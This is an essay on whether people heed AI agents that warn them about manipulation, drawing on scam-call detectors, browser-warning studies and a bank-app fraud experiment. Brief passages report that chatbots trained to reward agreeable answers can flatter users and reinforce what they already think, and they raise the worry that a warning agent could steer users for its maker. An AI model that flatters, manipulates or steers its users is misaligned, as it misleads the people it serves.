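# Would people heed a personal AI that warns them about manipulation?

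## What a protective agent does and what it means to heed it

A protective agent is software that works for its user by watching incoming calls, messages or chatbot replies for signs of manipulation and responding when it finds them, usually with a warning. The standard example is a fake bank call, in which the caller claims to work for the user's bank, reports suspicious activity on the account and offers to help move the money to a new, secure one. The caller may also fake the number on the screen so that it matches the bank's, which Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* calls spoofing. Google staged such a call in 2024 to demonstrate how a phone could respond. According to AARP's *Google Uses AI to Detect Fraud and Scams on Android Phones*, an alarm sounded while the caller was still talking, and the screen showed "Likely scam" with a reason: "Banks will never ask you to move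 your money to keep it safe."

After the phone gives its warning, the caller is still on the line, probably with an explanation ready, and the user has to decide whom to believe. Heeding the warning means changing what one does because of it, for instance by hanging up and calling the bank on a known number. Someone who understands the warning and half believes it but still sends the money has not heeded it, and neither has someone who was about to hang up anyway.

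### Manipulation and persuasion

Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness in judgment, while persuasion offers reasons that the person can weigh. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, but add that the two overlap. For example, a car dealer persuades by mentioning low fuel consumption, which the buyer can check, but manipulates by inventing a rival buyer to hurry the sale.

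The fake bank call is an easy case because the caller lies about nearly everything. Most cases are harder, because manipulation and honest persuasion often differ in what the speaker wants, which the words alone may not reveal. A bank's real fraud department also makes urgent calls about suspicious activity. Smith and colleagues use a list of 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. Honest people use all of these too. Doctors appeal to authority, for example, and a warning that the last train leaves at eleven may be true. A detector that looks only for tactics will flag some honest people and miss a patient manipulator who avoids the listed ones.

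With chatbots, there may be nobody with an aim to hide. Smith and colleagues note that training that rewards agreeable answers can lead a model to reinforce whatever the user already thinks, even if nobody instructed it to. This exploits a weakness in judgment, but it is doubtful that it hides an aim. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) counts such flattery as manipulative. Yet even in its conversations scripted to contain manipulation, human coders did not always find what the script called for. So some warnings will rest on contestable judgments, and a user who disagrees with one is not necessarily being foolish.

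### What the agent does, step by step

The agent first needs access to the conversation. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes a scam detector released on Pixel phones in 2025. An AI model on the phone analyses calls as they happen, without recording the audio or sending it to Google. The feature is off by default for calls, beeps so that both parties know it is running, and never runs during calls with the user's contacts. Excluding contacts protects privacy and presumably avoids many false alarms, but it also leaves out manipulation by relatives, partners and friends.

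The next step is classification. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone-scam detector that transcribes speech and uses a language model to classify the call after each speaker's turn, with the conversation so far as context. The first version allowed two answers, fraud or safe. It caught nearly every scam in the Chinese-language test calls, but it was prone to false alarms. In one ordinary call, an airline employee was rebooking a passenger's flight, and the model labeled the call fraud at the fifteenth utterance because the employee had mentioned "payment" for the change fee.

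When the agent suspects manipulation, it still has to decide whether and when to interrupt. Shen and colleagues added a third answer, "uncertain", which let the system wait for more of the conversation. It then followed the flight call to the end and classified it as safe. But waiting can also mean missing scams. They tested one of the models, ERNIE-3.5, on invented calls in which even the innocent conversations contained suspicious words. Adding "uncertain" raised the share of fraud verdicts that were correct from 70% to 85%, but lowered the share of scams caught from 100% to 94%. The models in this test are old now, and current ones would probably do better on both measures. Some trade-off would remain, though, because the evidence may not exist early in a call, and by the time it does the victim may have sent the money.

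The agent then warns the user. For calls on a Pixel phone, the warning is a sound, a vibration and text on the screen. For text messages, the user gets a notice with options to dismiss it or to report and block the sender. In this basic design the software does not intervene further, and the user decides whether to hang up, ask the caller a hard question, or carry on.

### What has to happen in the user

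Psychologists who study safety labels and signs have a model of what happens after a warning goes out. It is the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which Michael Wogalter of North Carolina State University developed with colleagues in the 1990s. As Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, present it, a warning travels from a source through a channel to a receiver. Inside the receiver it has to get through attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation before it can affect behaviour. A later version, which Mayhorn and Wogalter (2010), in *Preface to the Special Issue*, set out, splits attention into switching to the warning and staying with it. A block at any stage can end the process. Applied to the bank call, the stages look like this:

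| Stage | How the warning could fail there | What a researcher could measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticed | The phone is at the user's ear, with the screen out of sight | Whether the user remembers a warning |
| Understood | The user takes "likely scam" to mean the fraud that the caller is reporting | Whether the user can explain the warning |
| Believed | The number is the bank's, and the caller says these alerts are often wrong | How likely the user thinks a scam is |
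| Motivating | The user has doubts, but fears losing the savings by doing nothing | Whether the user intends to hang up |
| Acted on | The user means to hang up, but the caller keeps talking | Whether the call ended and the money stayed put |

Each stage needs its own measure because the remedy depends on why the warning failed, which a count of losses cannot show. A more prominent warning might help people who sent the money because they never saw the original, but it will mostly annoy people who saw it and trusted the caller more.

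The other reason is that success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. Wogalter and colleagues consider behavior in real settings the ideal test, but they concede that cost and risk rule it out in most studies, so researchers often ask about intentions instead. Companies do something similar. Google cites its own research and a survey of early users as evidence that its alerts have made people more cautious and helped them avoid scams. That is encouraging, but the survey relies on self-reports, and a user who hung up on a suspicious caller cannot know whether they would have done so without the alert.

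A warning can also affect a later stage without affecting an earlier one. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, one kind of warning made people less likely to follow a chatbot's slanted recommendations but no better at pointing out the manipulative replies. This result doesn't fit well with a strict reading of C-HIP as a chain. Perhaps a warning can make people more careful in general without teaching them what to look for.

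The model also comes from settings such as the labelling of bleach, where nobody is there to argue that the warning is mistaken. Mayhorn and Wogalter do count other people among the surroundings that affect how someone processes a warning, but a scammer can dispute the warning directly and change the argument as soon as the user hesitates.

### How to count warnings and responses

An active warning interrupts the task and requires a choice before the person can go on. A passive warning, such as an icon or a coloured banner, requires no action, so a person can overlook it. An early version of the DISARM interface had a compulsory notice partway through the chat as its active warning and a side panel listing the chatbot's tactics as its passive one. Test users rarely opened the panel. A phone's scam alert falls between the two types, since it is hard to miss but the call continues if the user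 does nothing.

Two rates describe how users respond to active warnings. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that users continue past, and the adherence rate is the remaining share, after which they take the safe course. If users continue past 30 of 100 warnings, the click-through rate is 30% and the adherence rate is 70%.

The agent makes errors of its own, either false alarms (warnings about something that was not manipulative) or misses (manipulation that drew no warning). Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, depends partly on the base rate, which is how common manipulation is in everything the agent examines. Shen and colleagues' results imply that about half of their invented calls were scams. The same detector would have lower precision on a phone that gets mostly honest calls.

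These errors make the click-through rate hard to interpret. Suppose that 70 of 100 warnings are correct and 30 are false alarms. A user with perfect judgment would continue after only the 30 false alarms, for a click-through rate of 30%. A user who obeys every warning has a rate of 0%, which looks better, but that user has hung up on 30 honest callers. The rate also leaves out misses. Adherence is not the same as heeding, because some people would have taken the safe course without a warning. To find out how many, a study needs a comparison group that gets no warnings.

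### What exists in December 2026

Phone scam detection is the most widespread form of protective agent. *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google's scam detection for calls now works on eligible Pixel phones in 15 markets and on some Samsung phones in the United States, Canada, India and Japan. A related feature, which looks for callers who impersonate the user's contacts, is available worldwide and has flagged more than one million suspected fake calls since June. That figure does not measure how many flags were correct or what people did next.

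*Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in October Google announced an opt-in mode for text messages in which its Gemini models use the context of the conversation to assess the intent of unknown senders. Android has also begun to go beyond warnings, for example by blocking changes to some security settings during calls from unknown numbers. Agents that watch chatbots are at an earlier stage. DISARM and AI Watchdog are research prototypes.

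General personal agents have spread much faster. OpenAI launched Dots, its proactive assistants inside ChatGPT, for Pro subscribers in September. They have been available worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan since December 2, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Dots work across a user's apps and look for ways to help before the user asks, for instance by catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill. They can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, and Plus users in the United States can now approve purchases inside ChatGPT (Ortiz 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI is working on having them join meetings, take notes and answer the user's questions privately. An assistant that can do that could presumably also warn the user privately that a salesperson is bluffing.

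Meta released its agent, Muse, on September 8. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Muse sends emails, books appointments, buys things and phones customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). The article also quotes security specialists who would not trust Muse with so much personal information. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responds that it stores passwords and card numbers where Muse cannot read them.

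Dots and Muse are primarily assistants, not guards against manipulation, but they already have much of the access that a protective agent needs, and they can act as well as warn. They also belong to companies with their own commercial interests. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do.

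### Four views

People who have thought about such warnings disagree about what will come of them:

- People will ignore the warnings, because a warning gets in the way of what they are trying to do and loses its force with repetition.
- People ignore bad warnings, and will heed one that is clear, well timed and offers an easy way out.
- The agent should block or delay the harmful step, because someone in the grip of a skilled manipulator is the person least able to use a warning.
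- The agent becomes one more source of influence over its user, with errors and commercial interests of its own.

Experiments can test, stage by stage, whether people ignore warnings in general or only bad ones. Whether software should hold up a payment that its owner has ordered is partly a question of who gets to decide. Someone could accept that half of all victims will talk themselves into ignoring any warning and still think the victims have the right to do so. False alarms also do more harm when an agent blocks things than when it only warns, since a user can dismiss a mistaken notice in a second but may badly need the call that a mistaken block cuts off. The worry about influence grows as warnings get better, because an agent that people almost always obey could steer them wherever its maker liked.

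## The view that people will ignore the warnings

People can doubt that warnings work without thinking that users are lazy or foolish. Someone talking to their bank or haggling over a car wants to get that done, and a warning interrupts them, usually over something that turns out not to matter. Once they have learned this, they will ignore the next warning too, even if it is right. Better wording or a bigger red triangle would then make little difference.

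Most of the evidence comes from web browsers, and it suggests that people ignore warnings because they do not look at them, do not understand them, or judge, often correctly, that they are wrong. A louder warning can help only people who did not look, and a clearer one only people who did not understand. The software has to be right more often to win back people who have learned that its warnings are usually wrong.

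### Not looking

Phishing is the use of fake emails and websites to steal passwords and other personal information. In the mid-2000s, several browser toolbars were meant to help people spot it. Wu, Miller and Garfinkel (2006), in *Do Security Toolbars Actually Prevent Phishing Attacks?*, tested three kinds in a laboratory. Their 30 participants played the personal assistant of a fictional man and worked through 20 of his emails, five of which were phishing attacks. One toolbar showed facts about each website, such as its age and country of origin. Another showed whether the site used an encrypted connection. The third displayed a verdict, with a red light and the words "Potential Fraudulent Site".

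Participants fell for between about a third and nearly half of the attacks, depending on the toolbar. With only ten people per toolbar, the differences between toolbars do not mean much. The researchers had asked everyone to pay attention to the toolbar, but many did not look at it. Others looked but explained away what it showed because the page seemed right. One participant noticed that a supposed Yahoo page came from Brazil and decided that Yahoo must have opened a branch there.

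In another experiment, which Andrew Patrick reviewed in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to log in to their bank's website several times. Some used their own accounts and others played a role with an invented one. The researchers gradually removed the signs that the site was safe, starting with the lock icon and the "https" in the address, which show that a connection is encrypted. All 63 people whose responses they could verify logged in anyway.

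Next they removed a picture that each customer had chosen when signing up. The bank shows the picture so customers can recognise the real site, and tells them not to enter a password without it. 92% of the people using their own accounts still entered their passwords. Finally, the researchers showed a full-page Internet Explorer warning that advised against continuing, and 53% of all participants logged in, including 36% of those using their own accounts. The full-page warning was the only active one, and the only one that stopped many people.

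A protective agent could fail in the same way if it just put a small icon beside a message. Suppose a friend writes, "Fine, I'll spend my birthday alone." The user is thinking about how to reply and may never look at the icon, much as DISARM's test users rarely opened its side panel. An interruption would be harder to miss, but it is more awkward in a conversation than on a web page because the other person, such as a salesperson, will notice the user pausing to read the warning. Designers may therefore prefer passive warnings for everyday manipulation, even though users are likely to overlook them.

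### Not understanding

Other browser warnings were hard to miss but also hard to understand. Many concerned certificates, which websites use to prove their identity to a browser. If the browser cannot verify a certificate, somebody may be intercepting the connection and posing as the site. In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst showed 22 people pop-up warnings about fraudulent certificates, and 15 of them carried on without hesitating.

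In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) asked 409 internet users what they thought several certificate warnings meant. Some of those who would have continued past the warnings gave reasons unrelated to the danger, such as believing they were safe because they used a Mac. An intercepted connection can expose a password sent from any computer.

Understanding a warning did not always make people more cautious. When a warning meant that a site's certificate belonged to a different website, people who understood this were less likely to continue to the site than people who did not. But people who understood that a certificate had merely expired were more likely to continue. This was reasonable, because an expired certificate usually means the site's owner forgot to renew it.

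The researchers then invited 100 people to a laboratory and showed each of five groups of 20 a different warning. Two of the warnings were the researchers' own designs, meant to be clearer than the existing ones. Participants had to look up information in their own bank accounts and find a book in a university library's catalogue, and a warning appeared before each website. They could also get the information in other ways, such as by phoning the bank.

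| Warning | Went on to the bank | Went on to the library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox 2 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Firefox 3 | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| New design on a single page | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| New design that first asked what kind of site it was | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Firefox 3's warning stopped more people than the warnings in the other two browsers, but not necessarily because they understood it better. Getting past it took several steps, and some participants stopped because they mistook it for an ordinary page that had failed to load.

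The single-page design did best at the bank, but almost half of the group still continued past the warning. At the library, 16 of 20 did. Confusion alone would not explain this difference, because the same people saw the same warning in both places. They seem to have noticed that a stranger who intercepts a library search gains very little.

Warnings from a protective agent can at least use plainer language, since most people have never thought about certificates but know what a guilt-trip is. It is harder to establish whether such a warning is true. A certificate either matches the website's name or does not, whereas the message about the birthday could be manipulation, honest disappointment or both. A user who sees "possible emotional pressure" might conclude that the friend is lying or that it would be wrong to go, though neither follows.

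The scam alert in Google's demonstration avoided this problem by giving a reason the user could check against the call, namely that banks never ask customers to move money to keep it safe. When a salesperson flatters the user, the best reason the AI can give may be that salespeople flatter customers, which the user already knows.

### How realistic the experiments were

Participants in all these experiments knew that researchers were studying them. Patrick liked the bank study but thought it exaggerated how often people would ignore the same signs at home. The study took place in a Harvard classroom, with volunteers who had come to help improve online banking and would receive $25. They could not complete the tasks without logging in. Research participants tend to do what they think the experimenter wants. Patrick compared the bank customers to the people in Stanley Milgram's experiments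 who gave what they believed were electric shocks because a researcher told them to. Participants may also have trusted that a university would not let anyone steal their money.

Patrick also suspected that the most careful people had dropped out. Three refused to sign the consent form over privacy concerns, and five said they had forgotten their login details, which might have been an excuse. A colleague of one of the researchers replied in the comments that people forget passwords all the time, and that disliking being watched does not make someone better at spotting a missing lock icon.

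This dispute seems to make only a limited difference to the results. If all eight had used their own accounts and had refused to log in at every sign of trouble, the share of people going past the full-page warning would have fallen from 36% to 27%, and the share ignoring the missing picture from 92% to 70%.

Whether participants had something of their own at stake probably matters more. Among those who played a role, 63% logged in despite the full-page warning, compared with 36% of those whose own accounts were at risk. Everyone in the toolbar experiment by Wu and colleagues played a role, so people using their own accounts would probably have been more careful. But real users don't have a researcher asking them to watch the toolbar. On balance, the laboratory studies probably understate how often people heed warnings, and later field data from Chrome and Firefox showed people heeding some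 warnings much more often.

For phone scams, though, some of these distortions make the experiments more realistic. A participant who enters a password because a researcher seems to expect it resembles a victim who moves money because a supposed bank employee expects it. Patrick also objected that the bank study raised the risk gradually, which may lead people to accept more of it than they would all at once, but scammers can do the same.

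### Judging that the warning is probably wrong

Another argument for the pessimistic view is economic and does not depend on laboratory studies. Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who reject security advice are usually making a sensible economic choice, because following the advice takes constant effort from everyone, while only a few people fall victim to any given attack.

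Suppose a share *p* of users suffer a harm *H* each year, and following some advice lowers that share by Δ*p*. The average user then gains Δ*p* × *H* a year, so the advice is worth following only if the yearly burden of following it is smaller than that. If the burden is greater than *p* × *H*, following the advice does more harm than the attack, even if the advice works perfectly.

Herley applied this test to the advice that people should check web addresses for signs of phishing. He assumed that 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year and that each victim spends ten hours sorting out the damage. The expected loss is 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or about 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much. Even if checking prevented all phishing losses, it would save time only if it took less than about 0.36 seconds a day. Herley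 mistakenly gives this limit for advice that halves the risk, but such advice would have to take half as long.

To convert this into money, Herley valued the time of 180 million American adults online at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hour of every user's time | 180 million × $14.50 | $2.6 billion |
| One minute a day for a year | $2.6 billion × 365 ÷ 60 | $15.9 billion |
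| Victims' clean-up time in a year | $2.6 billion × 2.22 ÷ 60 | $96 million |
| Money lost to phishing in a year | Herley's earlier estimate with Dinei Florêncio | $60 million |

The stolen money came to 33 cents per user, and banks usually refunded it. The estimates are rough, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Even one second a day per user would cost about $265 million, more than the stolen money and the clean-up time combined.

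This calculation concerns advice that people have to follow constantly, whereas a warning takes up time only when it appears. Its value therefore depends on how often it is right. Herley concluded that close to 100% of certificate warnings were false alarms, and knew of no evidence that one had ever saved anyone from harm. The warnings appeared when honest websites had let a certificate expire, used one that did not match the site's name, or issued their own instead of getting one from a recognised authority. Phishing sites hardly ever triggered them, because most did not use certificates and the few that did had valid ones.

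The warnings may have stopped some attacks despite the missing evidence, since a user who turned back would not know what would have happened. But later research found many false alarms. Akhawe, Amann and colleagues explained in *Here's My Cert, So Trust Me, Maybe?* (2013) that browsers left the decision to the user because they could not tell an attack from a harmless mistake in a website's settings. Real attacks were rare, and the false alarms used up people's attention. For *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (2017), Acer and colleagues studied more than 300 million certificate errors from Chrome users and reported that ordinary faults were still causing hundreds of millions of unnecessary warnings a month.

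Certificate warnings may still have been useful, because they gave attackers a reason to avoid forged certificates. Herley notes that criminals did better with no certificate than with one that might set off a warning. Warnings can therefore deter attacks even if every one that people see is false. The same could happen with a protective agent. Scammers would learn to avoid whatever triggers its warnings, but honest bank staff and salespeople would not bother, so a growing share of the warnings would be about honest people.

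In other respects a protective agent does better on Herley's test than address-checking did. The software does the monitoring and takes up the user's time only when it finds something suspicious, which is close to Herley's recommendation to direct advice at the people most at risk. The losses can also be larger. The bank guarantees Herley cites cover money taken without the customer's permission, but the victim of a fake bank call sends the money personally. If a scam deceived the same 0.37% of users but cost each victim $5,000, the expected loss would be $18.50 per user per year. At the hourly rate Herley uses to value users' time, that would justify spending about 77 minutes a year on prevention instead of two.

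It can also make sense to heed a warning that is probably wrong. Suppose that only one in a hundred warnings about bank calls is correct, but that heeding the correct one saves $5,000. Heeding a warning then saves $50 on average, and hanging up and phoning the bank takes a few minutes, so the user should still hang up. Ignoring certificate warnings was reasonable because the chance of a real attack was close to zero, not just below half.

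Ignoring a warning about a friend's guilt-trip or a salesperson's flattery is easier to defend. Often the user stands to lose only an evening or the price of a jacket. There is also no easy, safe way to check, like phoning the bank, since asking a friend "are you manipulating me?" could damage the friendship whatever the answer is. And whereas a browser usually has better information about a certificate than its user does, an agent that has read a few messages doesn't have better information about a friendship than the people in it. The user may know, for example, that the friend really has had an awful month.

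Still, people can misjudge these cases for a long time without finding out. Herley treats users' behaviour as a better guide to the real risks than experts' warnings, which is plausible when victims notice their losses, as phishing victims can when money is missing. But someone who was flattered by a salesperson into buying an overpriced jacket may believe that it was a good jacket, and will then remember the agent's warning as another false alarm.

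## The view that well-designed warnings are heeded

Most of the warnings in those experiments were poor by later standards, and optimists think that is why people ignored them. If they are right, a protective agent's warnings could work well, as long as its designers avoid the mistakes that early browser designers made.

Records of what people do at home support part of this view. Chrome and Firefox ask users for permission to report how they use the browser, including how they respond to warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million warnings from the spring and early summer of 2013. Some were about phishing sites, some about certificates, and some about malware, which is harmful software that a website may try to install. All were active warnings that filled the page but let the user continue. The click-through rates were:

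| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people heeded the warning. Firefox's rate for certificate warnings is the least certain, because it comes from only about 11,000 warnings, all shown to people testing unreleased versions of the browser.

These figures fit Herley's argument that people ignore warnings that are usually wrong. Both browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on a Google list that was almost never wrong, and people heeded these warnings more often than certificate warnings. But accuracy cannot be the only factor, since Chrome users ignored phishing warnings from that list twice as often as Firefox users did.

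The browsers used the list differently for malware. If a well-known site carried an advertisement from a listed site, Chrome warned people away from the whole page, while Firefox blocked the advertisement without a warning. Akhawe and Felt suspect that many Chrome users disbelieved such warnings because they trusted the well-known site. A protective agent would have the same problem if it correctly warned a user that a criminal had taken over a friend's account, because the user trusts the friend.

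### Why Chrome users ignored more warnings

The largest gap was for certificate warnings, and differences in what appeared on the screen can explain only part of it. Firefox's warning showed a policeman, called the connection "untrusted" and took three clicks to get past, compared with one in Chrome.

For some important sites, including PayPal and Twitter, Chrome did not let users past a certificate error. Akhawe and Felt left these errors out of the click-through rate because users had no choice. If people are especially careful on such sites, excluding the errors makes Chrome users look more reckless than they were. This could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the two browsers' click-through rates.

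Firefox also remembered, by default, when a user had decided to trust a site. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. In Firefox, this person sees two warnings and continues past one, for a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome warned people on every visit, so the same person sees ten warnings and continues past nine, for a rate of 90%. Repeated warnings could also distort measurements of a protective agent. If the agent flags every message from a pushy relative whom the user has decided to put up with, one decision will look like dozens of ignored warnings.

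Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues showed randomly chosen Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning to isolate the effect of design (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, 2014). These users continued past it 56% of the time, compared with 68% for Chrome's own warning. The copy lacked Firefox's final confirmation box, where about 15% of people turned back. Allowing for that, the researchers concluded that design explained between a third and half of the gap between the two browsers' rates.

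Several design details made little difference. Adding a drawing of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light to Chrome's warning changed the click-through rate by less than two percentage points. Requiring an extra click also discouraged very few people. In the copied warning, 98% of those who clicked the first button also clicked the second, apparently because they had already made up their minds.

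In Akhawe and Felt's data, 47% of the Chrome users who continued past a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. Users still responded to the type of error, continuing past 82% of warnings about an unrecognised issuer but only 57% of those about an expired certificate. It isn't obvious that they should be more wary of expired certificates, which are usually harmless. Akhawe and Felt suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the site used to work.

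Click-through rates don't measure people's reasons. For *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018), Malkin and Egelman, with Robert Reeder and others at Google, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings as they encountered them. According to Google Research's summary of the study, people continued or turned back for many different reasons, which depended on the situation. No single failure, such as habituation, explained most of the bad decisions. This is mildly encouraging for optimists, because people had not simply stopped paying attention to warnings. But it also means that no single improvement will fix warnings, and designers will have to address many small misunderstandings one by one.

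### Interrupting people

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, compared active and passive warnings directly. They told 60 people in Pittsburgh that they were taking part in a study of online shopping. Each person bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item on eBay, using their own credit card and email account. After each purchase, the researchers sent a phishing email that threatened to cancel the order unless the person followed a link. All but two people followed at least one link, and what happened next depended on the browser:

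| Warning | People in the group | Entered details on a fake site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox 2, active | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7, active | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer 7, passive | 10 | 9 |
| No warning | 10 | 9 |

The groups were small, and people were grouped by the browser they already used, so other differences between the groups might have contributed. Still, the passive warning clearly failed. It was a small box that took up to five seconds to appear and vanished if the person was typing. Six of the ten people missed it at least once for this reason, and two of them never saw it.

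Internet Explorer's active warning was impossible to miss, but it looked much like the browser's certificate warning. Half of the people in that group thought they had seen it before, and several said they always ignored it. They had apparently learned from false alarms about certificates to ignore a correct phishing warning. Firefox's phishing warning did not look like any of its other warnings. A protective agent could cause the same confusion if its alert about a fake bank call looked like its notices about flattery.

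One participant ignored the Internet Explorer warning because the browser still let them continue, and said "I figured it couldn't be that bad". A warning that doesn't block people can suggest that continuing is a reasonable choice.

The people who heeded the warnings often misunderstood them. Two Internet Explorer users closed the page, clicked the link in the email again, and repeated this four or five times before giving up. They had not read the warning and thought the site was broken. About a third of the people who left the fake sites because of a warning still believed that Amazon and eBay had sent the emails, so they expected to lose their orders. They had kept their passwords safe, but a caller claiming to be from Amazon might well have fooled them by asking about the cancelled order.

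### Safety without understanding

Google later achieved something similar with millions of people. In 2014 it replaced Chrome's certificate warning with a design that Felt, Ainslie and colleagues had developed and later described in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). The old warning had the heading "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" above a paragraph about operating systems and security credentials. Its buttons for leaving and continuing were equally prominent.

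The new heading was "Your connection is not private", followed by a single sentence about attackers who might steal information such as passwords. A bright blue button took the user away from the site. The only other option was a plain grey link marked "Advanced", which revealed the link for continuing. The researchers call this opinionated design, which means using visual cues to favour one choice.

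They tested the text and the layout separately on people who used early versions of Chrome, with between 4,000 and 4,700 warnings in each condition:

| Text | Layout | Adherence rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The clearer text had almost no effect by itself, while the new layout nearly doubled the adherence rate. When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so the improvement was not just due to novelty.

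The researchers had hoped that people would also understand the new warning. They collected 7,537 answers to short survey questions about the texts of five warnings, including Chrome's old and new ones. One question asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked getting malware on their computer or having a hacker read the email. The second answer is correct. With the new text, 49% of people chose it, about what guessing would produce, compared with 38% with the old text.

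Another question asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% chose bank statements, with either text. Most people thought a hacker could see everything on the list, including documents on their own computer. They did realise that an attack was more likely when paying bills than when watching films, but all five texts did equally well on this.

So a warning can steer people to safety without their understanding the danger. The team would have preferred people to make informed decisions, but for a protective agent, steering them may often be good enough. Someone who is frightened and on the phone with a supposed bank employee may not be able to follow an explanation of how scammers fake phone numbers, but could still press a large button to hang up.

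But a layout that makes people turn back without understanding why will also do so when the warning is wrong. Since most certificate warnings were false alarms, most of the extra people who turned back were probably avoiding harmless websites. The researchers could not tell which warnings were about real attacks, so they could not measure how many people the new design protected. The same layout on a warning about a friend's message would make more people ignore the friend, even when the friend was sincere.

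### A bank app with a way out

The largest test of warnings against scams comes from Britain, where criminals often persuade people to send them money by bank transfer. This is called authorised push payment fraud because the victim orders the payment. The Open Banking Implementation Entity, which sets technical standards for British banks, paid for an experiment on how a bank's app could prevent it. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports the results.

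In an online survey, each participant received three payment requests and used an imitation bank app to make or cancel each payment. One request was an invoice for a new kitchen, one was for a laptop on Facebook Marketplace, and one was for overdue tax. For each participant, the researchers randomly chose which request was fraudulent and when it appeared. The fraudulent request contained clues such as awkward wording or an odd email address.

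The control version of the app had warnings like those that British banks already used. The other versions added one or more of these features:

- Behavioural warnings emphasised how much money the user might lose or appealed to social norms.
- Calls to action were prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or phoning the bank.
- The risk-based approach asked extra questions about the payment and mainly showed warnings when it seemed risky.

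The possible combinations made eight versions, each of which went to about 1,100 people. The percentages below come from adding the estimated effect of each version to the results for the control group:

| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Genuine payments made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 22% | 57% |
| Behavioural warnings | 18% | 51% |
| Calls to action | 10% | 43% |
| Behavioural warnings and calls to action | 8% | 37% |
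| Risk-based | 23% | 65% |
| Risk-based with behavioural warnings | 22% | 67% |
| Risk-based with calls to action | 4% | 50% |
| Risk-based with both | 6% | 49% |

The best version reduced the share of participants who fell for the fraud by 81%, from 22% to 4%. Behavioural warnings alone reduced it by 18%, and the risk-based approach alone did not reduce it. In every version with the extra buttons, 10% of participants or fewer fell for the fraud, compared with at least 18% in every version without them.

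Akesson and colleagues think the buttons worked because people who are already suspicious need a reminder that they can cancel and an easy way to do it. This seems plausible. Most people in the control group avoided the fraud, so the clues were not hard to spot. Some of the others may have had doubts but confirmed the payment because that was the app's obvious next step. An earlier report on the experiment, Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021), offers another explanation for the failure of the risk-based approach. Removing unnecessary warnings helped with genuine payments, but the remaining warnings may not have been convincing enough.

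#### Genuine payments that people cancelled

The buttons also stopped many genuine payments. Adding them reduced the share of genuine payments that went through from 57% to 43% in the control version, and from 65% to 50% in the risk-based version. Comparing the best version, which combined the buttons with the risk-based approach, with the control therefore understates how many genuine payments the buttons stopped, because the risk-based approach made up for about half of the loss.

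Fraud was also far more common in the experiment than in real life. For every 100 participants, the best version prevented 18 fraudulent payments and 14 genuine ones. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, and the app stopped the same share of each kind as it did in the experiment, it would stop about 390 genuine payments for every fraudulent one.

Wrongly cancelled payments would probably be a much smaller problem in practice. People know whether they have ordered a kitchen, and they can make a cancelled payment the next day. Participants had only a short description to go on, and the instructions warned them that some payments might not be legitimate. They also seem to have been very suspicious, given the incentives. They were playing for real money, at £1 for every £1,000 in the survey. In the tax scenario, paying a genuine bill of about £1,346 earned half that amount, paying a fake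 one lost all of it, and failing to pay a genuine one lost £5,000. Ignoring a rule that nobody could finish with less than zero, participants would have done best to pay unless the bill was more than about 80% likely to be fake. Yet the control group cancelled 43% of all genuine payments.

The researchers also tested an inaccurate version of the risk-based app, which wrongly treated some genuine payments as risky. About 14% of its users fell for the fraud, the same as with the accurate version, and they made 56% of genuine payments, compared with 59% with the accurate version. So a few false alarms did little harm. But nobody made more than three payments, which left little time to lose trust in the app, and the inaccurate version never missed a fraud.

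#### Warnings that wore off

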